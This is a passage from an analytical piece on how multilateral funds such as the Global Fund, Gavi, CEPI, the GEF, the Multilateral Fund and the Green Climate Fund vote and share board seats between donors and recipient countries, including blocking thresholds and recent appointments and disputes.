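Either man would have won by the second fallback, so points would have decided the contest. Nobody can say who would have led, because the 2006 votes recorded whom members would accept, not whom they preferred. When two candidates remain, a member who gives one 5 points and the other 3 creates a lead of two, but a member who gives one 5 points and leaves the other off the ballot, as the procedure allows, creates a lead of five. Members who refuse to compromise therefore have more influence on the result. In 2006 each side had about the same number of these members, so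 the ten who would accept either man would probably have decided the outcome.

The fallbacks also weaken the double majority's protection. At the second fallback, ten donors and four implementers could appoint a director whom six implementers opposed. At the third, either group, if united, would need only one vote from the other. A group that expects to win at a lower threshold has less reason to seek a candidate the other side can accept, though it will still have to work with the colleagues it outvoted. Even the last step may not produce a director, because a candidate still needs 11 votes.

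The board has adopted these steps only for choosing an executive director. That seems sensible, because somebody has to run the organisation, whereas a policy motion that fails usually leaves the old policy in place.

### The 2026 appointment

The search for Sands's successor began in February 2026. The Global Fund's *Executive Director Selection Process Update* scheduled interviews for July and September, a shortlist of four or five for late September and a decision for October. The Global Fund (2026) announced five finalists on 30 September. On 28 October the Global Fund (2026) announced that the board had appointed Mark Dybul, an American doctor who had run the Fund from 2013 to 2017.

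*Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), a report for the news site Health Policy Watch, says people had largely expected the choice. Its sources said Dybul had strong backing from the US administration. The four other finalists were Richard Hatchett of the vaccine research funder CEPI, Janti Soeripto of Save the Children US, the Novartis executive Lutz Hegemann and the Tanzanian diplomat Joyce Msuya.

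There appears to be no public record of whether Dybul won two thirds of both groups or needed one of the fallbacks. Members vote anonymously, and the Fund's legal department keeps the ballots in a confidential file. The board did choose him at the meeting it had set aside for the purpose, so a long deadlock is unlikely.

Secret ballots give some protection against the kind of pressure Rivers described in 2006, because donors cannot see how anyone voted and so cannot retaliate. They also prevent 22 African governments from checking how their shared member voted. The Fund has become more open about candidates since 2006, when it refused to release their names although all five had been willing to go public. Rivers objected that this left people in recipient countries with no way to make their views known to their board members.

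### The record on ordinary business

Leadership contests are a small part of the board's work. The board approved 45 decisions between 1 November 2024 and 22 January 2026, about three a month, according to the Global Fund's *Annual Report on Status of Board Decisions* (2026). Around 20 were administrative, such as adopting an agenda or replacing a committee member. The Fund also classes rejected and withdrawn motions as administrative, but its register for the period contains no motions of either kind.

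That is a good record for such a demanding rule, but it makes the board look somewhat better than it is, because a proposal that lacks support may never reach a vote. The bylaws also let a motion pass without a vote unless four members of one group object.

The hardest of the 45 decisions came in November 2024 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the board revised the four policies that most determine who receives the Fund's money and how they may use it. The Global Fund (2024) called the changes unprecedented and reported that the board approved them unanimously. But the Developing Country NGO Delegation told the board that both the debate and the decision on the allocation method were "challenging and divisive", according to its *Key Outcomes from the 52nd Global Fund Board Meeting* (2024). The EECA Platform's *Key takeaways 52nd board meeting* (2024) reports that the NGO delegation from developed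 countries also "wrestled with" it.

The new method sends more money to poorer countries. It also gives tuberculosis and malaria a larger share of any country funding above $12 billion, while protecting essential HIV services. Eastern Europe and Central Asia stood to lose a disproportionate amount, as did Latin America and the Caribbean. These regions have two of the implementers' ten votes, so they needed two more to block the change. The three NGO members could have supplied those votes, and at least one of them shared the regions' worries, but everyone voted yes.

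One reason may be that the argument was between diseases and between regions rather than between donors and implementers. A board committee had also reviewed the evidence, including an independent evaluation, before the meeting. Part of the loss also depended on how much money was available for country allocations. After fundraising, the Fund had only $10.78 billion for these, so the larger share for tuberculosis and malaria seems not to have applied. The board later let staff move up to 2 per cent of country funds between diseases to meet urgent malaria needs, and they moved about 1 per cent.

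The board was no longer unanimous in February 2026, when it approved a smaller sum, $260 million, for Catalytic Investments, which pay for priorities that country grants do not adequately cover. The United States cast the only vote against, according to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026). Djoko Kamgain (2026) wrote in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* that the United States opposed the funding because some of it supports advocacy for groups at high risk of infection, work that the current administration dislikes.

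The United States can block major changes alone at the IMF and the World Bank, but at the Global Fund it needs three other members of the donor group to join it. None did on this motion. The United States could still contribute less in future, which would hurt the Fund. The Fund's latest fundraising round raised $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion.

In interviews for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives*, several people who know such boards well blamed the careful balance of constituencies for slow and inefficient decisions, and others said that large boards find it harder to agree on change. These complaints cover several organisations and are based on impressions rather than measured times. Slow decision-making is compatible with 45 approvals in under 15 months, because a list of approvals doesn't include the months that members may have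 spent preparing each motion.

### Africa's case for another seat

Sub-Saharan Africa's governments have two of the board's 20 votes. One member represents 22 countries in eastern and southern Africa and the other represents 24 in western and central Africa, according to the African Constituencies, which have asked for at least one more seat. (Other counts give 47 countries in all.) These countries receive more than 70 per cent of the Fund's money but have only 10 per cent of the votes, though that is about twice the region's share at the IMF or the World Bank.

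*It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, 2025) argues that representation should reflect need and how badly the issue being decided affects people. By its figures, the two constituencies account for 95 per cent of the world's malaria deaths, 60 per cent of HIV deaths and 33 per cent of tuberculosis deaths. Deaths are a better basis for the argument than grants, because the board itself sets the rules for sharing out grants, and basing votes on money received would merely reverse the IMF's practice of basing them on money paid in.

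The African Constituencies also argue, on practical grounds, that one board member has to speak for countries with different priorities. The member for the eastern and southern constituency represents South Africa, South Sudan and 20 other countries on each of the 20 or so topics at a meeting. When the board discusses how to influence the market for health products, South Africa wants to make more medicines and vaccines at home. South Sudan has almost no pharmaceutical industry, and only United Nations agencies have managed its grants. Its priority is to build systems that the Fund would trust enough to let the health ministry manage the grants.

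Nalugala and colleagues also expect an extra seat to make the Fund's programmes work better. This part of their case is weaker because the studies they cite mostly concern national ownership, meaning that a country's own government shapes and helps to pay for its health programmes. A third African board member might increase such ownership, but this is an inference.

The proposal has stalled twice. In 2014 members quickly dropped it and asked the African side for a better argument and more evidence. Between October 2023 and July 2024 they discussed it informally but never put it before the board. Many did not want to revisit the board's composition shortly before a fundraising round. Donors and civil society groups also worried about "balance" and thought the African members should do more with the seats they had, for example by strengthening the African Constituency Bureau, which supports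 them. Nalugala and colleagues reply that Africa could have both a stronger bureau and another seat. They suspect that donors want to keep control of the money and that NGOs are protecting their own share of it.

Critics have also said that Africans already have representation through civil society members or the Eastern Mediterranean seat, whose constituency includes North Africa. The African Constituencies reply that NGOs cannot represent governments and that North Africa's health problems differ from those further south.

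Adding a third African seat to the implementer group would do little to upset the balance with donors, because the board counts the two groups' votes separately. Donors would keep the same power to block motions. The implementer group, with 11 members, would need eight votes to pass a motion and four to block one. The three African members would then need one ally to block a motion, while the current two need two allies.

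The choice of an executive director is an exception. In the last two fallback votes, the board counts all votes together, and the 11 implementers would have a majority on a board of 21. In the third fallback, they could appoint a director without any donor's support. The board could prevent this by also adding a donor seat or by dropping the third fallback. Neither change would weaken the African members in ordinary votes.

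Adding a seat requires a change to the bylaws. The board can amend them at any time, subject to approval by the Swiss supervisory authority, but without consensus the motion would need two thirds of each group. Four donors could block it, as could the three NGO members and one government from another region. The barrier is still lower than at the IMF or the World Bank.

Donors have more freedom to decide who holds their seats. The bylaws assign the implementing governments' seats to particular regions but do not specify which donors fill the other eight seats. In February 2026 the board welcomed South Korea as a new donor voting member, apparently without adding a seat.

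The subject came up again in July 2026, when the board discussed how to run itself with less money. According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), members strongly supported shorter agendas, fewer low-value reports, stronger committees and more work online and between meetings. Many also warned against shrinking delegations or moving business out of formal meetings before checking how this would affect constituencies with few staff. Some delegations are large and others have little support, so a change that saves everyone time could still widen the gap between them.

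Several implementing countries wanted any reform to strengthen their representation, and some called for a wider review of who sits on the board. Members agreed to continue the work carefully and in stages but did not add an African seat.

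## Constituency seats beside independent members at Gavi and CEPI

Nine of the 27 voting members of Gavi's board represent no country or organisation. The board appoints them for their personal skills. The other 18 represent governments, agencies, companies and charities. Gavi counts all 27 votes together, so the countries it supports have no separate veto, unlike implementers at the Global Fund.

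### One count of 27 votes

In its statutes, Gavi (2018) divides the 18 representative seats as follows.

| Represented on the board | Seats |
|---|---|
| Governments of implementing countries | 5 |
| Donor governments | 5 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 1 each |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| Vaccine makers in industrialised countries | 1 |
| Vaccine makers in developing countries | 1 |
| Civil society organisations | 1 |
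| Research and technical health institutes | 1 |

The chief executive also sits on the board but has no vote. Gavi gave the same totals in May 2026, when it last updated its public description of the board.

Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a motion needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions are not counted, whereas at the Global Fund an abstention works as a vote against. When all 27 members vote, 18 can pass a motion and 10 can block it.

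| Members voting together | Votes | Allies needed to block | Allies needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing countries | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Implementing countries, civil society and developing-country vaccine makers | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Donor governments | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Donor governments, Gates Foundation and industrialised-country vaccine makers | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Unaffiliated members | 9 | 1 | 9 |
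| Implementing countries and donor governments | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| All 18 representatives | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Gavi's five implementing countries cannot pass a motion by themselves, and they can block one only if no more than 14 members vote, which is the board's quorum. When all 27 members vote, the other 22 can carry a motion with four votes to spare even if all five vote no. At the Global Fund, four implementers can always block a motion. If Gavi counted its five implementing countries as a separate group with the same two-thirds threshold, any two of them could do so.

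Donor governments have the same power on paper, since they also have five votes and need five allies to block a motion. The unaffiliated members need only one ally, but they cannot block a motion that all 18 representatives support, because 18 votes are just enough to pass it. Their votes matter when the representatives disagree.

Under Gavi's statutes, only the full board can change the list of eligible countries, or approve the long-term strategy and new funding programmes. Implementing countries therefore speak and vote on the rules that determine who receives vaccines, which gives them more say than most borrowers have when the IMF sets its lending limits. They share their seats, however. *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet that the American health policy organisation KFF updated in August 2026, counts 56 countries eligible for Gavi's help this year, or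 about 11 for each seat. The seats are regional, with one covering French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa, for example, and another combining countries in the Americas and Europe.

### How private individuals joined the board

Gavi began as a partnership without its own legal personality. In July 1999 the Gates Foundation, which had indicated it might provide $750 million, convened the prospective partners for a trial board meeting. The first formal board met that October, with members from WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, donor governments, developing countries, drug companies and research agencies. A month later the Gates Foundation signed a grant agreement for the $750 million, spread over five years. Developing countries had a place on the board from the start, though most of the money that made the board possible came from one donor.

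A separate charity, later called the GAVI Fund, raised and managed money for the partnership under a board of private individuals. In 2008 the partnership's board and the charity's board merged to become the board of a single Swiss foundation. Representatives received two thirds of the votes and unaffiliated members one third.

The unaffiliated members were meant to supply expertise that health ministries and aid agencies often lack. Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) list accounting and audit, investment, private fundraising, law, marketing, advocacy and health care among the skills to look for. Such skills are useful to an organisation that had $13.6 billion available between 2021 and 2025. Gavi also expects these members to be impartial and describes them as having no professional association with its work.

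For a time, independent members had much more weight than implementing countries on the Gavi board's smaller Executive Committee. *Amendments to Statutes and By-Laws* (2012), a presentation to the board, set out three seats for independent members on that committee and one for all developing-country governments. The committee's duties were to include approving commercially sensitive decisions about buying vaccines. The board abolished it in 2017. The present committee for market-sensitive decisions is somewhat more balanced. The 14 members appointed for 2026 include the health ministers of Ethiopia and Burkina Faso and three donor officials.

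### A donor seat depends on a pledge

Donors decide among themselves which governments fill their five seats. Each seat has an "anchor donor", and smaller contributors group themselves around it. In the minutes of its December 2025 meeting, Gavi (2025) names the anchors for 2026 as the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, the European Commission and Norway. Canada provides the alternate for the British member, and Australia provides the alternate for the German member. An alternate can attend and vote in the member's place. The Commission and France swap the roles of member and alternate every year.

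The United States is not on that list, although an American official sat on the board in 2025. Gavi raises money for five years at a time, and the US government made no pledge for 2026–2030. In *Scoop*, a report for the development news site Devex, Ravelo (2026) quotes a Gavi spokesperson as saying that donors allot the seats "based on financial commitments for each strategy period". According to KFF, the United States had provided 13 per cent of Gavi's funding since it was founded.

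In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the country would stop funding Gavi because it ignored vaccine safety, but he gave no evidence, according to *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters report on the news site KSL. The main objection was to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. At the December 2025 board meeting, one member warned that the US would suspend direct funding, and access to an American credit line, unless Gavi changed the vaccines it supports. The chair of the programme committee answered that current evidence supports the safety of thimerosal in multi-dose vials.

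On 29 July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the immediate release of $600 million for Gavi that Congress had already approved. HHS said that Gavi had committed in return to work towards replacing several vaccines containing mercury with newer ones. It also said that the United States "expects to resume its place on the Gavi Board", though KFF still described the country as off the board on 6 August.

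Donor governments as a group have five votes on the Gavi board, however much they give. The United States provided 13 per cent of the funding and had one vote in 27, or 3.7 per cent. A larger pledge cannot take a vote away from an implementing country, but funding determines which donors vote, and a government that pledges nothing can lose its place. Implementing countries also contribute, by paying part of the cost of their vaccines, but this does not affect how many seats they hold.

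Tying seats to commitments for the whole period gives donors a reason to pledge in time. It also discourages governments from helping to direct other people's money while giving none of their own. But a donor in dispute with Gavi loses its seat just when the other members most need to argue with it, and the dispute may then move to private talks between that government and Gavi's staff.

In 2026, the United States won promises about vaccines from Gavi while it had no vote on the board. One vote in 27 would hardly have been enough to win them. Its influence came from the money it was withholding. HHS may overstate what the pressure achieved, since it also takes credit for job cuts at Gavi's Geneva offices. Gavi had its own reasons to save, having raised a little over $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion. HHS acknowledged that the vaccine changes still need the board's approval, but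 the administration has said that future support will depend on progress.

Restoring the American seat could be awkward because no donor seat is vacant. The board has appointed the British member until August 2027, the German member until the end of 2027, and the Japanese member until the end of 2028. A constituency may replace its representative at any time, so the donors could rearrange their groups or ask someone to step aside. Adding a sixth donor seat would avoid this but give donor governments more votes than implementing countries.

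### What implementing countries want changed

In a paper on its committees, Gavi (2017) described stronger participation by developing countries as "work in progress". Eight years later, its Governance Committee was still consulting implementing countries about it. According to Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2025), these countries wanted to keep seats based on regions rather than on "programme segment", Gavi's own classification of countries. They also wanted wider reforms to strengthen their part in decisions.

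Their joint body, the Implementing Country Caucus, then requested stronger representation on the board, more leadership posts on its committees, and greater diversity among the unaffiliated members, according to Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026). The Governance Committee set up a task force and referred the questions to an external evaluation of the board. It wants this evaluation to be more ambitious than earlier ones and to assess whether Gavi's whole governance model is still suitable. One topic is how to strengthen implementing countries' participation "while maintaining an effective Board size".

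Those two aims may be hard to reconcile. The 2018 statutes cap the board at 30 members and require two representatives for every unaffiliated member. The board has 28 members, including the chief executive. The next larger board that keeps the ratio would have 20 representatives, ten unaffiliated members and the chief executive, for a total of 31. Giving implementing countries another seat would therefore mean taking one from someone else or changing the statutes, which requires consensus or two thirds of all board members.

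If the board dropped the ratio and gave implementing countries two more seats, they would have seven of 29 votes. Blocking a motion would still take ten, so they would need three allies instead of five. This would help, since the civil society member and the developing-country vaccine makers might be two of the three. But counting implementing countries' existing votes separately would increase their power to block far more than two extra seats would.

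Gavi had planned the evaluation for early 2026, but the Governance Committee agreed the terms of reference only in March, and the evaluation had not begun by July. Gavi appears not to have announced any decision on extra seats by early December 2026.

The request for leadership posts has had more success. At its July 2026 meeting, the board named Ethiopia's health minister, Mekdes Daba, its vice-chair and the chair of its Governance Committee, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive*. The committee proposes candidates for the board and its committees, so its chair can influence who joins them and what the reform debate covers.

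Under the 2020 procedures, a representative who becomes vice-chair stops voting and speaking for the constituency on the board. An alternate takes over both tasks, so the constituency gains no extra vote. The vice-chair also has no vote on the Governance Committee, and the alternate cannot step in there. A vice-chair from an implementing country can run the committee's meetings but has to give up advocacy to do so. The rule is fair for a neutral chair, but it makes the post a poor substitute for representation.

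### CEPI, where independents are the majority

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds research on vaccines against emerging infectious diseases. CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) commit it to speeding up this research and to enabling "equitable access" for people at risk. Many of them live in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs).

CEPI relies on independents much more heavily than Gavi does. CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2023) provide for 12 voting members:

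- three who represent governments or international organisations that invest in CEPI
- one who represents non-profit investors
- eight independents, who serve as individuals.

An Investors Council elects the first four, and the board elects the independent members. WHO may send a representative, who can speak but not vote.

CEPI's 2023 articles reserve no voting seat for developing countries. A government could gain a say by investing and joining the Investors Council. The *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) would also require it to sign a non-disclosure agreement, declare its interests and send its representative to an induction programme. Those conditions seem manageable for a health ministry, so the main obstacle for a poor country is probably finding the money to invest.

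In 2022 outside reviewers recommended that CEPI add representatives of LMICs and civil society to its board (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*). CEPI's 2023 articles of association still had no seats for either group. An independent member can come from an LMIC and know its health system well, but no government chose that person or can call them back to explain a vote.

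There is a reasonable case for this design in research funding. CEPI funds vaccine developers, many of whose projects will fail, and choosing between them takes scientific and commercial judgement. A board of health ministers would not obviously choose better. The case is weaker when the board decides which diseases to work on, or what a company must promise about supply and price in return for a grant. Those decisions affect who is eventually protected, and the countries concerned may well disagree with investors about them.

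### What independents add and whom they answer to

Almost every representative on Gavi's board has a stake in its decisions. Implementing countries receive the vaccines, companies sell them, and some of the agencies receive funding for their help. Independent members have no such stake, so they can ask whether a programme is worth its cost without worrying about their own budgets. They can also vote on each question on its merits, because no ministry or head office tells them how to vote.

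Independents make it harder for any one group to block a decision. If Gavi's board consisted only of the 18 representatives, a motion would need 12 votes and seven members could block it. The five implementing countries would then need two allies to block a motion. With the nine independents on the board, the implementing countries need five allies, as do the donor governments. This should help the board avoid deadlock, provided the independents do not vote as a bloc.

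Unaffiliated members reduce the voting shares of donors and implementing countries equally, but the loss is more serious for implementing countries. A donor that is outvoted can still reduce its next pledge, as the American case shows. A country that depends on Gavi for vaccines has no comparable threat and must rely on its votes and on persuasion.

Gavi's constituencies pick their own representatives, while the board appoints the unaffiliated members. The Governance Committee defines the skills required for the unaffiliated seats, runs the search and nominates the candidates. In 2025 the committee added an implementing-country representative to the panel that recruits these members. The board can also approve appointments by email if nobody objects during a period of at least eight business days. A single member can therefore stop the email procedure, but not an ordinary vote.

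Gavi chose its present chair through a fairly inclusive process. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, took an unaffiliated seat and the chair in January 2026. Gavi says that implementing countries, donors and partner organisations all had senior representatives on the search committee, and its minutes of October 2025 record unanimous support for her (Gavi, 2025). In her declaration of interests, Clark lists positions as chair of an international partnership for maternal and child health and of an alliance for health policy research (Gavi, 2026). Such experience is useful in a chair, but it shows that an unaffiliated member can be independent of the board's constituencies and still belong to the same professional world.

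Once appointed, an unaffiliated member answers mainly to the rest of the board. Removing one before the end of a term takes the votes of three quarters of the other voting members, or 20 of 26. This rule protects a member who annoys a powerful donor as much as one who ignores the implementing countries, whose five votes are far too few to remove anybody.

Making the nine independent members more diverse, as the caucus has requested, would bring in people with first-hand experience of vaccination programmes in poor countries, but they would have no authority to accept a deal on a government's behalf. That authority matters most when money is short and the board must decide which countries get less, because a health minister has to defend the cut at home even if an auditor has confirmed the figures.

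Gavi could partly address the problem without adding any seats. Its 2020 procedures allow the Governance Committee to propose new ways of nominating members, subject to the board's approval. The committee could let implementing countries nominate candidates for some of the nine seats, with the same requirements for skill and independence. Those members would still vote as individuals, but the countries that depend most on Gavi would have helped choose them.

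## Double majorities and equal splits in environment, agriculture and research funds

At the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, a contested motion needs both a majority of countries and a majority weighted by money contributed. Two other environmental funds split their board seats evenly between developed and developing countries. An agricultural fund originally divided votes equally among three blocs but later dropped that system. These bodies use the term "developing countries", which covers many of the LMICs but also some high-income states, such as Saudi Arabia.

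### Countries and contributions at the GEF

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a pilot programme at the World Bank. Its participants agreed in April 1992 to change its structure, according to the Instrument, its founding document. Donors were used to the Bank's weighted votes, while developing countries preferred one vote per country, as in the UN General Assembly. The restructured fund of 1994 combined the two voting systems.

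By 2023 the Global Environment Facility had 184 member countries and 32 seats on its Council, according to a comparison of international boards by the Green Climate Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit. Developing countries fill 16 of the seats, developed countries 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union the other two. Council members seek consensus first. If they vote, a motion needs the support of 60 per cent of participating countries, and those in favour must together have given 60 per cent of all contributions to date.

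With 184 countries, a motion needs 111 votes on the first count, so 74 countries can block it. Developing countries can easily reach that number, but there are too few donors to do so alone. On the second count, countries that have given more than 40 per cent of the money can block a motion, and only donors can reach that share, though it may take just a few large ones. Because a motion must pass both counts, neither side can pass one alone.

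Because the GEF counts contributions cumulatively, a donor that stops giving keeps the voting weight of its past contributions, though this weight shrinks as others pay in more. At Gavi, a government that pledges nothing can lose its place on the board. The GEF also lets a Council member who represents several countries cast their votes separately, so a small country that disagrees with the rest of its constituency can still have its vote counted as it wishes. An IMF director has to cast all of a constituency's votes as a block.

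Amending the Instrument requires consensus in the GEF's Assembly, where all the participants meet, and then adoption by the UN agencies and the World Bank, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Amendments to the Instrument*. This is formally harder to achieve than the 85 per cent the IMF requires, but five Assemblies have amended the text, according to its latest edition (Global Environment Facility, 2025). An amendment that moved votes from one side to the other would be harder to agree on.

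### Seven and seven at the Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol requires, and to cut down on hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. According to the fund, its Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, and the parties to the protocol elect them every year. The chair alternates between the two groups every year.

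Under the committee's rules of procedure, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members vote only when all efforts at consensus have failed. A motion then needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of each group. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee* page, the purpose is to ensure that neither donors nor recipients dominate the Fund.

When all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority requires ten votes, so any five members can block a motion. Four can block it only if they all belong to the same group, because that leaves only three of the group's seven members in favour. The separate majorities therefore affect the outcome only when one group votes yes unanimously and the other splits three in favour and four against.

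The rule on the Multilateral Fund's committee differs slightly from the Global Fund's, which requires two thirds of each group. Three donors and three implementers cannot block a motion at the Global Fund, but three members from one side and two from the other can block one on the committee.

### Twenty-four vetoes at the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund (GCF), the largest of the multilateral climate funds, has 24 board members, 12 from developed countries and 12 from developing countries, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Of the 12 developing-country seats, Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold three each, according to *The Deciding Factor* (Hopkins and Rastogi, 2023), an analysis of the board's decisions. Small island states and the least developed countries (those the UN lists as the poorest and most vulnerable) hold one each, and the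 last seat is for developing countries that fit none of these groups.

Under the GCF's founding document, the board decides by consensus and is to write a procedure for cases where consensus fails. For years the board could not agree on one. Bose (2019) reports in *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* that in 2014 members from developed countries wanted votes linked to contributions and members from developing countries refused. Bose was writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but describes both sides' positions in some detail.

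In the meantime, every member had a veto. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* gives two examples. In 2017 the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. In 2018 the American member blocked a Chinese project, although the United States had gone back on $2 billion it had pledged to the fund.

### The failed meeting of July 2018

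The board met in Songdo, South Korea, from 1 to 4 July 2018. Members expected to consider nearly $1 billion of funding proposals and start the fund's first formal replenishment, in which donors promise new money. They did neither, according to Down To Earth's *Despite growing demand for climate fund, nations fail to agree on replenishment*.

Some of the Green Climate Fund board's trouble was almost accidental. The developing countries' co-chair, Paul Oquist of Nicaragua, was absent, and the board could not choose a replacement. Nobody had properly consulted the developing countries' members about the agenda either. Devex's *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over* reports that these problems took up almost half of the four-day meeting.

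The rest of the dispute was over replenishing the fund. Developed countries wanted a voting procedure and several other policies in place first, and developing countries objected to such conditions. Zaheer Fakir, a South African board member and former co-chair, discussed the fund's policy gaps and the polarising effect of replenishment in an interview with Arkin (2018), *Q&A*.

A voting rule would probably not have helped at this meeting, because the board had split between its two halves, and any rule that protects each half lets it block the other. At its next meeting, in Bahrain that October, the board agreed to start the replenishment without a voting rule, while every member still had a veto, as Devex's *In Bahrain, UN Green Climate Fund board meeting shows a house back in order* reports. It also rejected a voting procedure that the co-chairs had proposed. This was the meeting at which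 the United States blocked the Chinese project.

### The voting rule of 2019

By early 2019 the developing countries were themselves divided. According to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019), members for the most vulnerable countries joined donors in wanting a vote, so that money would flow faster, while emerging economies resisted. But emerging economies also had a reason to agree to one, since the latest veto had affected China.

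Donors made their contributions to the replenishment conditional on a voting rule, and several called the lack of one a "governance crisis". The Egyptian member replied that nobody had produced enough evidence of a crisis. The Brazilian member agreed that the lack of a rule was not the fund's main problem but did not want one member to be able to veto decisions.

The co-chairs proposed a threshold of two thirds of the whole board and two thirds of each group, much like the Global Fund's. Members' views did not follow the usual division between developed and developing countries. The United States wanted 75 per cent, China and France preferred a lower threshold, and Egypt wanted any three members of one group to be able to block a policy.

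On 9 July 2019, the Green Climate Fund's board adopted a compromise voting procedure that eight of its members had drafted. A motion passes if four fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more members from either the developed-country or the developing-country group vote against it. The Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019) confirms that the board may use the procedure only as a last resort.

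At full attendance, four fifths of 24 means 20 votes. The table compares the result with the other double majorities, assuming that everybody votes.

| Board | What a motion needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| GEF | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | 74 of 184 countries, or givers of more than 40% of the money |
| Multilateral Fund | 10 of 14 members, including 4 of each 7 | 4 members of one group, or any 5 |
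| GCF, as proposed in 2019 | 8 of each 12 members | 5 members of one group |
| GCF, as adopted in 2019 | 20 of 24 members, with no more than 3 against in either group | 4 members of one group, or any 5 |
| Global Fund | 7 of each 10 members | 4 members of one group |

The GCF's co-chairs proposed letting a motion pass with 16 votes, but the final rule requires 20. Blocking a motion takes the same number of members at the GCF as at the Multilateral Fund, but the GCF's board has ten more members who could object.

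Before any vote, the co-chairs must also find that members have exhausted all efforts at consensus. They have to consider whether the board discussed the matter at earlier meetings, how many members object and how urgent it is. If anyone disputes the finding, it needs a four-fifths vote to stand. Five members can therefore prevent a vote on a proposal, as well as defeat the proposal if a vote is held.

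Some subjects still require consensus. The board cannot vote on a policy that would exclude any developing country from a type of finance the fund offers, or on one that lets contributors restrict their money to certain regions or sectors. It also cannot vote to close the fund, move its headquarters or change the voting procedure. These exceptions seem to have mattered as much as the threshold, because a country can more easily accept losing a vote that cannot end its eligibility. Members from Egypt, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had all asked for access to finance to be protected, and some developing countries' members told Third World Network afterwards that the decision had met their concerns.

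Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia was less satisfied. He said the least developed countries, which have one reserved seat, would need four times the effort of other groups to block anything. That slightly overstates the problem, since these countries can also hold regional seats, as Mali has done. But none of the eight members who wrote the compromise came from a least developed country. The four from the developing side represented Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay and Armenia.

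### How the board has used it

The board has used the vote at least twice since 2019, both times to approve a project. It held the first vote at its next meeting, in November 2019, on a green development fund in the Chinese province of Shandong. The Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions* record 19 votes in favour, two against and one abstention for an award of $100 million. This was almost certainly the project that the United States had stopped a year earlier. Either of the two objectors could previously have blocked it alone, but they now needed two more votes.

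The second case, in July 2024, was a $151 million award for food production and rural livelihoods in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and South Sudan. *UPDATES* (2024), from the civil society observer network GCF Watch, describes how it came to a vote. Sweden wanted studies of the countries' fragility before the fund paid out. Mali and the Gambia thought that the conditions were unrealistic and that the countries should get help instead. The members agreed on the conditions after the fund's staff promised to help the countries meet them. The United States still objected because its federal policy bars support for countries it considers to be engaged in human trafficking. Redrafting could not remove that objection, so the co-chairs called a vote, and the project passed 23 to 1.

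This is roughly how a fallback ought to work. Members settled all but one of the objections through negotiation and voted on the last. The rule may also discourage lone objections that never reach a vote, though nobody can count those.

The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *SPR Synthesis Topical Brief* concluded in 2022 that voting and decisions between meetings were making the board more efficient. Hopkins and Rastogi found that the board took 91 decisions in 2020 and 2021, 38 of them between meetings. But only ten of the 91 concerned strategy or policy. The pandemic had moved most meetings online, which probably made long negotiations harder.

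In its full review a year later, the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit judged that equal representation "brings legitimacy but compromises efficiency". It found the board effective at approving projects but slow at making policy, although policy decisions had recently sped up. Many members thought the GCF gave developing countries more influence than the GEF did, but the GEF's Council members had reported a high level of trust and common purpose, which the GCF's board lacked.

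The evaluators attributed only part of this to the voting rule. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the developed countries' members came from finance or foreign ministries and knew how to manage funds. Many of the developing countries' members came from environment ministries and also served as climate negotiators, so they brought the habits of those talks to the board. In the governance survey, which only 50 people answered, about 40 per cent did not think the board's structure represented its membership as a whole.

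Equal representation also depends on members attending. Latin America and the Caribbean rotates its three seats on the GCF board every year, and several stood empty for long periods between 2020 and 2022. Absences can make it easier to block a decision at the Global Fund, but at the GCF it always takes four members of one group to block, so a group with empty seats has fewer members who could make up the four.

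### What the vote has not settled

The GCF's board now approves projects at a good pace. *10 Years into funding* (Schalatek and Adams 2026) reports that it approved 50 in 2025, worth $3.25 billion. Money still reaches countries slowly, and the fund had paid out only $6.5 billion of the $20.2 billion approved by then. Schalatek and Adams mention delayed projects and promised co-financing that never arrived, and a different voting rule would not fix either problem.

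The 2019 decision also provided for a secret ballot when there are several options, with repeated rounds until one option gets two thirds of the ballots. In March 2026 the board had to pick cities for its new regional offices from more than 40 offers. After three days it held a special ballot behind closed doors, chose five cities and announced the result as a consensus. Governments whose offers failed avoided a public defeat but could not find out who had voted against them.

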